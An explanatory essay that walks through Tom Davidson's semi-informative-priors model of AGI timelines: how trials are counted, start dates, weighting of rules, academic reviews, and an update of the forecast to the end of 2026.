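To set N for these trials, Davidson assumes that a typical field grows 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at that rate should get the same forecast as it would with calendar years. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers over twenty years. Since log(1.11)/log(1.043) is about 2.5, each year of AI research counts as 2.5 ordinary years. The period up to 2020 then counts as 159 years of failure, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 40. With N = 300, the forecast is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. This method gives 2.5 times as many future trials as calendar years do, but the forecast only doubles because there are also more past failures.

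Both growth rates are uncertain. If the typical rate is 8.6%, the forecast drops to 5.1%. Estimates of AI's own growth range from 3% to 21%, which gives forecasts from 3.2% to 11%.

### Counting computation

Davidson would have preferred to base compute trials on the total computation used in AI research, but this is harder to measure, so he bases them on the largest single system. He converts these trials by asking how many doublings of computation are worth one doubling of research.

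His answer comes from an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score 44-fold in seven years, which is about 5.5 halvings. At 11% growth, total research roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson uses five doublings as his central value. He notes that his thought experiment doesn't strictly allow this evidence about AI research, and that the evidence may understate what research contributes.

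At 4.3% growth, research takes 16.5 years to double, so each of the five doublings of computation counts as about 3.3 years. Davidson starts from the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million training its language model GPT-3. Together these make almost 59 doublings, or 193 ordinary years. For 2036 he assumes a further hundredfold fall in price and considers two levels of spending on the largest training run, $100 million and $100 billion. (The heading of his table for the higher level misprints it as $100 million.) All the conversions fit the same formula, with N = 300 and v = 1:

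| Trial | Equivalent years to 2020 | Equivalent years, 2021–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researcher-year | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| Compute, $100 million | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Compute, $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 12% |

Davidson's table gives 13% for the last case, but a footnote gives 12%. The forecasts depend as much on the exchange rate between research and computation as on the spending. If one doubling of computation counts as a full doubling of research, the forecasts become 13% and 22%, and if it counts as only a tenth of one, they become 4.4% and 8.1%.

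Averaging the two spending levels gives about 10%, but Davidson reports 15% for compute trials. The difference comes from three further estimates based on biology. They start from a colleague's median estimate that matching the human brain takes 10^15 operations per second:

- The lifetime estimate gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a system uses as much computation as a brain does in thirty years, or 10^24 operations. It counts failures from 1956 and gives 12%.
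- The evolutionary estimate gives AGI an even chance by 10^41 operations, roughly the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. It counts failures only from 10^21 operations, enough to run a brain for two weeks of testing, and gives about 17%.
- The log-uniform estimate spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41, and leaves 20% for higher amounts. It gives 22%.

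The evolutionary estimate is higher than the lifetime one, even though it assumes AGI needs far more computation, because it starts so late that it includes hardly any failures. GPT-3 is only about 2.5 orders of magnitude above the starting point of 10^21 operations, while an even chance of AGI comes 20 orders of magnitude above that starting point.

Davidson gives the four approaches equal weight, which puts half the weight on late starts. He doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses, and he says using them departs somewhat from the spirit of the project. The 10% figure is therefore closer to what his method alone supports.

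### Start dates

The start date should be a point before which failure says very little about the chance of success afterward. Besides 1956, Davidson considers 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable (for $1 billion), and 1945, the date of the first digital computer. He also tries 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, and 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. With calendar-year trials and v = 1, the forecasts for 2036 are:

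| Failures counted from | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

A late start date raises the high forecasts and hardly changes the low ones. The effect is larger when trials are researcher-years, because there are more failures to discard. Starting in 2000 raises the central researcher-year forecast from 8% to 10% and the high one from 15% to 25%.

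The last row is misleading because it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. Davidson corrects this by giving earlier years less weight, in proportion to world population, economic growth or technological progress, which he measures by growth in French GDP per person. He sets the average weight of a year since 1956 to 1. The roughly 7,000 years before 1956 then amount to 168, 220 or 139 trials. At N = 300, these extra failures lower the forecast from 4.2% to between 2.7% and 3.1%, rather than to 0.22%. Even Laplace's rule, with its first-trial probability of 1/2, gives only 5% to 7% when they are included.

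Moving the start date earlier, which adds k failures, is equivalent to keeping 1956 and increasing N to N + k/v. With v = 1, the 139 trials based on technological progress raise N from 300 to 439. With v = 0.5, they raise it to 578, and the forecast falls from 3.6% to about 2.2%.

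## Combining the settings and checking the forecast

The settings discussed so far give forecasts for 2036 that range from under 1% to 25%, and nobody can say with much confidence which are right. Davidson therefore averages several update rules. He weights each rule by how plausible it was before any failures, and calls the set of weights a hyperprior. The weights then have to change as failures come in, because some rules gave AGI a better chance of arriving by now than others did.

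### Weights that change with failure

Davidson explains this with the example of a red button. Each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if a hidden coin landed heads, and a 1% chance if it landed tails. Before the first press, the chance of a sound is 40.5%. If that press is silent, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a sound on the second press falls to 14%. Someone who kept the weights at 50% would still put the chance at 40.5%.

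Fixed weights also lead to contradictions. Suppose Alex gives equal weight to two theories, one on which each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and one on which the button never works. Alex must then give at least a 50% chance to three silent presses. But with fixed weights each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so three silent presses have a probability of 0.75³, or about 42%. An opponent could exploit this mismatch by offering Alex a set of bets on which Alex is certain to lose money. Davidson admits that he thought changing the weights was optional until he worked through arguments like this one.

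For AGI, you multiply each rule's initial weight by the chance it gave to the failures so far, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With v = 1, the chance of n failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N + n − 1). Starting from equal weights on three first-trial probabilities, with yearly trials from 1956, this gives:

| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
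|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The average forecast is 9.5% with equal weights and 5.4% with the 2020 weights. Most of the drop comes from the 1/10 rule, which is far outside Davidson's preferred range. With only the 1/100 and 1/1000 rules, weighted equally at the start, the forecast falls less, from 5.2% to 4.4%.

Each rule already lowers its own estimate after failures, and a hyperprior adds a second way of learning from the same failures. Davidson suggests raising v a little to compensate. In his example, a single rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and v = 0.5 falls to 1/500 after a hundred failures. An equal mix of rules with first-trial probabilities of 1/200 and 1/600 also starts at an average of 1/300, but it falls to 1/550. Raising v to 0.65 brings the mix back to 1/500, and he rounds the increase in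 v to about 0.2.

That correction is too small for someone who starts from v = 1. A single rule then falls to 1/400 and the same mix falls to 1/442, so the mix needs a v of about 1.6 to match the single rule. Mixing rules widens the range of difficulties, which has much the same effect as lowering v. At v = 1 each rule covers a narrower range, so mixing adds proportionally more. Even so, raising v from 1 to 1.6 adds less than half a percentage point to the central calendar-year forecast.

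### The chance that AGI is impossible

Every rule so far implies that AGI arrives eventually if research continues forever. To allow for the possibility that it never arrives, Davidson adds a rule that gives AGI no chance. This rule's weight rises with every failure, because it predicts failure with certainty. If its weight starts at 20% and the rest goes to the central calendar-year rule, its weight reaches 23% by 2020, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%.

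The effect is much larger for optimistic rules. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to 67%, and the forecast falls from 18% to 5.9%. With Laplace's rule, the weight rises to 94% and the forecast is only about 1%. A higher first-trial probability can therefore produce a lower forecast. Davidson finds such large moves toward impossibility implausible, since human beings already show that general intelligence can exist. He takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

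### The combined estimate

For his central estimate, Davidson gives 30% each to calendar-year, researcher-year and compute trials, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He divides the compute share among the rule that converts computation into research (5%), the lifetime estimate (10%) and the evolutionary estimate (15%). All the rules use v = 1, and the compute rules assume that the largest training run by 2036 costs $1 billion. The result can be worked out by hand:

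| Rule | Initial weight | Weight in 2020 | Chance by 2036 | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year | 30% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-year | 30% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, converted from research | 5% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Compute, lifetime | 10% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolutionary | 15% | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

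The contributions add up to 7.4%. Davidson gives the figure as about 8% in his summary, 7.5% in a table and 7.3% in a footnote. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%, so the median date is after 2100.

The hyperprior hardly affects the forecast here, which would have been 7.6% with the initial weights. The evolutionary rule starts with 15% of the weight but contributes almost two fifths of the forecast. Without it, and with the other weights scaled up to fill the gap, the forecast would be about 5.5%. This reliance on the evolutionary rule is a concern because the rule rests on a guess about the computation in all of evolution.

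This rule also helps explain why the combined forecast depends so little on v. Davidson reports that using 0.5 virtual successes lowers that forecast only from 7.3% to 6.6%. The calendar-year and researcher-year forecasts fall, but the evolutionary one rises from 16% to about 18%. With a smaller v, the first-trial probability must be higher to keep an even chance of AGI by 10^41 operations, and because the rule starts late, there are few failures to offset the increase.

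Davidson's low and high estimates change several inputs at once:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on late start dates | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Calendar-year / researcher-year / compute weight | 50% / 30% / 0% | 30% / 30% / 30% | 10% / 40% / 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
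| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson chose the weights by intuition and calls the two outer estimates quite extreme. The failures since 1956 had almost no effect on the low estimate, because all its rules assigned failure a probability of at least 90%. He concludes that past failure is a good reason to doubt very short timelines but a poor reason to be nearly certain that AGI is far off. In his framework, a forecast much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

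### Several tasks instead of one

The most obvious objection to the model is that the chance of success varies between trials. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. One reader of Epoch AI's guide to the method saw no reason to connect the chance on a "first trial" with the chance on all later ones, and called the idea useless.

Davidson tests how much the assumption of a constant chance matters. In one alternative model, AGI requires several independent tasks, each with its own first-trial probability and its own run of failures. The chance of AGI by a given year is the chance that all the tasks are finished by then.

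Suppose there are two tasks, and the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at 25%. Each task then needs about a 50% chance of completion in a hundred years, which means a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of finishing both in the first year is only 1/10,000, compared with 1/300 in the central case. By 2020 the chance that both are done is (64/163)², or 15.4%, and by 2036 it is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given no AGI by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

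(0.200 − 0.154)/(1 − 0.154) ≈ 5.4%

The forecast is 4.2% with one task and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because the model takes probability away from the early years while keeping the hundred-year total the same. Davidson also simulated a model in which the tasks must be done in order. This model delays success for longer, but after about fifty years its yearly chances of success are within roughly a factor of two of the original model's. He expects this to be true of any other reasonable model.

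This reply depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the hundred-year chance stays fixed. Someone who instead fixes the chance over five hundred years, starts from 1/1000 and assumes a hundred tasks can get a very low forecast for 2036. Davidson thinks confidence in that view would be unreasonable, but to allow for it he put more weight on AGI being impossible.

The other assumption is that the forecaster doesn't know how many tasks remain. The model knows only that at least one is unfinished, and for all it knows, only one is. Davidson shows what happens if you know that several independent tasks have each failed for 64 years, even if you use Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability of 1/2 for each:

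| Tasks known to remain | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

These figures would be the same if there had been a thousand tasks and researchers had finished all but three, because the tasks are assumed to be independent, so 997 successes provide no evidence about the last three. This assumption is hard to believe, so the table exaggerates the effect. But it shows that the factor of two holds only for someone who knows nothing about what remains to be done, and anyone who follows AI research knows something about that.

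### Evidence and deadlines

The model also leaves out how close AI already is to the goal. Davidson accepts that when progress toward a goal can be measured, people should usually extrapolate from the measurements instead. His method is unsuitable for predicting when a chip will hold a certain number of transistors, or when the next iPhone will go on sale if Apple has announced the date. He thinks it suits projects whose difficulty is deeply uncertain and whose progress is hard to measure.

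The model works badly when there is a likely end point. Suppose you are sure that AGI needs more than 10^20 operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40, and you treat each order of magnitude as a trial. With v = 1, the model gives a 57% chance of AGI within the first three of the twenty orders of magnitude. Its long tail always leaves some probability beyond the end point, and the only way to keep that probability down to 10% is to put most of the rest near the start. Raising v helps, but even with unlimited virtual successes, the chance reaches 50% after six orders of magnitude, compared with about eleven for an even spread. Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in such cases, as he does in his log-uniform estimate.

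Another objection is that the method would give a real chance to almost anything, such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that these cases call for different inputs, such as a lower first-trial probability and more weight on impossibility. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it means the result depends mostly on the forecaster's judgment about the inputs.

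### The academic reviews

Three reviews came from academics: one by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, one by the computer scientist Joe Halpern and one by the economist Robin Hanson. Hájek and Strasser questioned the assumption of repeated trials with a constant chance of success, and Davidson replied at length with arguments like those above.

Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. His main objection was to the hyperprior. Averaging several probability distributions into one number hides how unsure the forecaster is. A coin you know is fair and a coin you know nothing about both get 50%, though you might reasonably treat them differently. He preferred to keep the distributions separate, with a weight on each, and to choose the action that minimizes the worst weighted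 regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available.

In his reply, Davidson gave an example in which investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. AGI is far away under four of five equally weighted distributions. Investing then has an expected payoff of 3/5, so someone who maximizes expected payoff doesn't invest. But the worst regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so someone who follows Halpern's rule does. Davidson agreed that the choice of decision rule could matter, and said that comparing rules would have taken a much more ambitious project. The objection implies that 8% may not be enough to act on, but not that the estimate should be higher or lower.

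Halpern also worried about factors nobody had thought of. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival to stop it from building AGI first. Either event would change the chance of success. Davidson accepted that his results were one perspective and not a complete analysis.

Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout. Davidson's published report scatters some of its assumptions. The low estimate uses v = 0.5, which appears in an appendix but not in the main tables. For the high estimate, the conclusion lists 16% growth in researcher-years, while the appendix lists 11% for the researcher-year rule.

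### The forecast at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, the central calendar-year rule has 70 failures, assuming nobody has built AGI. The chance for 2027 is 1/370, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. With v = 0.5, these become 1/440 and 2.2%. The chance by the end of 2036 fell from 4.2% to 2.6% almost entirely because ten years are left instead of sixteen. At the end of 2020, the same rule gave 2.7% for the next ten years.

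The full set of weighted rules gives about 4.5% for 2036 if research and computation have grown steadily along the path Davidson projected. He made a similar check for readers who thought the state of AI in 2021 ruled out AGI for the next five years. Assuming no AGI by 2025 cut his central figure from 8.0% to 4.6%.

Compute trials may have gone faster than that. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations. A $1 billion training run in 2036, after the hundredfold fall in prices that Davidson assumed, would use about 6.5 × 10^27, which is 14.4 doublings more. The number of trials since GPT-3 depends on the size of the largest run so far:

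| Largest run by the end of 2026 | Doublings since GPT-3 | Share of the growth projected to 2036 | Equivalent ordinary years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 5.1 | 35% | 17 |
| 10^26 operations | 8.4 | 58% | 28 |
| 10^27 operations | 11.7 | 81% | 39 |

If the largest run used 10^26 operations, six years would count as 28 ordinary years of failure. Under the rule that converts computation into research, this would lower the chance that the next doubling of computation produces AGI only from 0.66% to 0.63%. The number of doublings still to come matters far more. The rule would give a 3.7% chance of AGI by 2036 if growth slowed so that the largest run that year was still 6.5 × 10^27 operations, and about 8% if growth continued at the same pace.

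All these numbers assume that AGI doesn't exist yet. The same reader of Epoch AI's guide pointed out that AGI might be a matter of degree, which is hard to fit into a model that counts only failures and one success. Someone who believes current systems already meet Davidson's definition would have to record a success, leaving nothing to forecast.

### Why other forecasts are earlier

The method gave later dates than other approaches even when it was new. In the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one commenter recalls that the median was about thirty years for Ajeya Cotra's framework, significantly longer for semi-informative priors, and significantly shorter for a later report on "compute-centric takeoff". Davidson also wrote that later report, in which he modelled the details of AI development that he had deliberately left out in 2021.

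More recently, a guest interviewed by Robert Wiblin recommended a mix of work that would be worthwhile whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. The guest evidently considers next year a serious possibility, but the weighted rules, updated to the end of 2026, imply a probability of only about half a percent that AGI arrives then.

The gap comes from evidence that the method excludes. In 2021 Davidson listed several reasons to move away from his starting point. Surveys of experts and Cotra's framework supported higher probabilities. Economic history pointed both ways, because growth in the United States had been steady for 150 years while some models of the world economy predicted a sharp acceleration. The state of AI supported lower probabilities in the near term, since no system was close to running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research.

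That last piece of evidence has changed the most. AI systems have improved enormously since GPT-3, but the person in isolation since 1956 knows only that six more years have passed without AGI and that research and computation have grown somewhat. The method can only lower their yearly estimate, however impressive the systems become. So although 4.5% is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about modern AI, it is a poor final estimate for anyone familiar with it.

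Better evidence could also improve the starting point. Davidson suggested that future research list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century, then check how well the method would have predicted which of them arrived. Such a list would include the failures missing from his collection of past successes. With enough cases, it could also help set v by showing how quickly the chance of success falls among projects that have already failed for decades.
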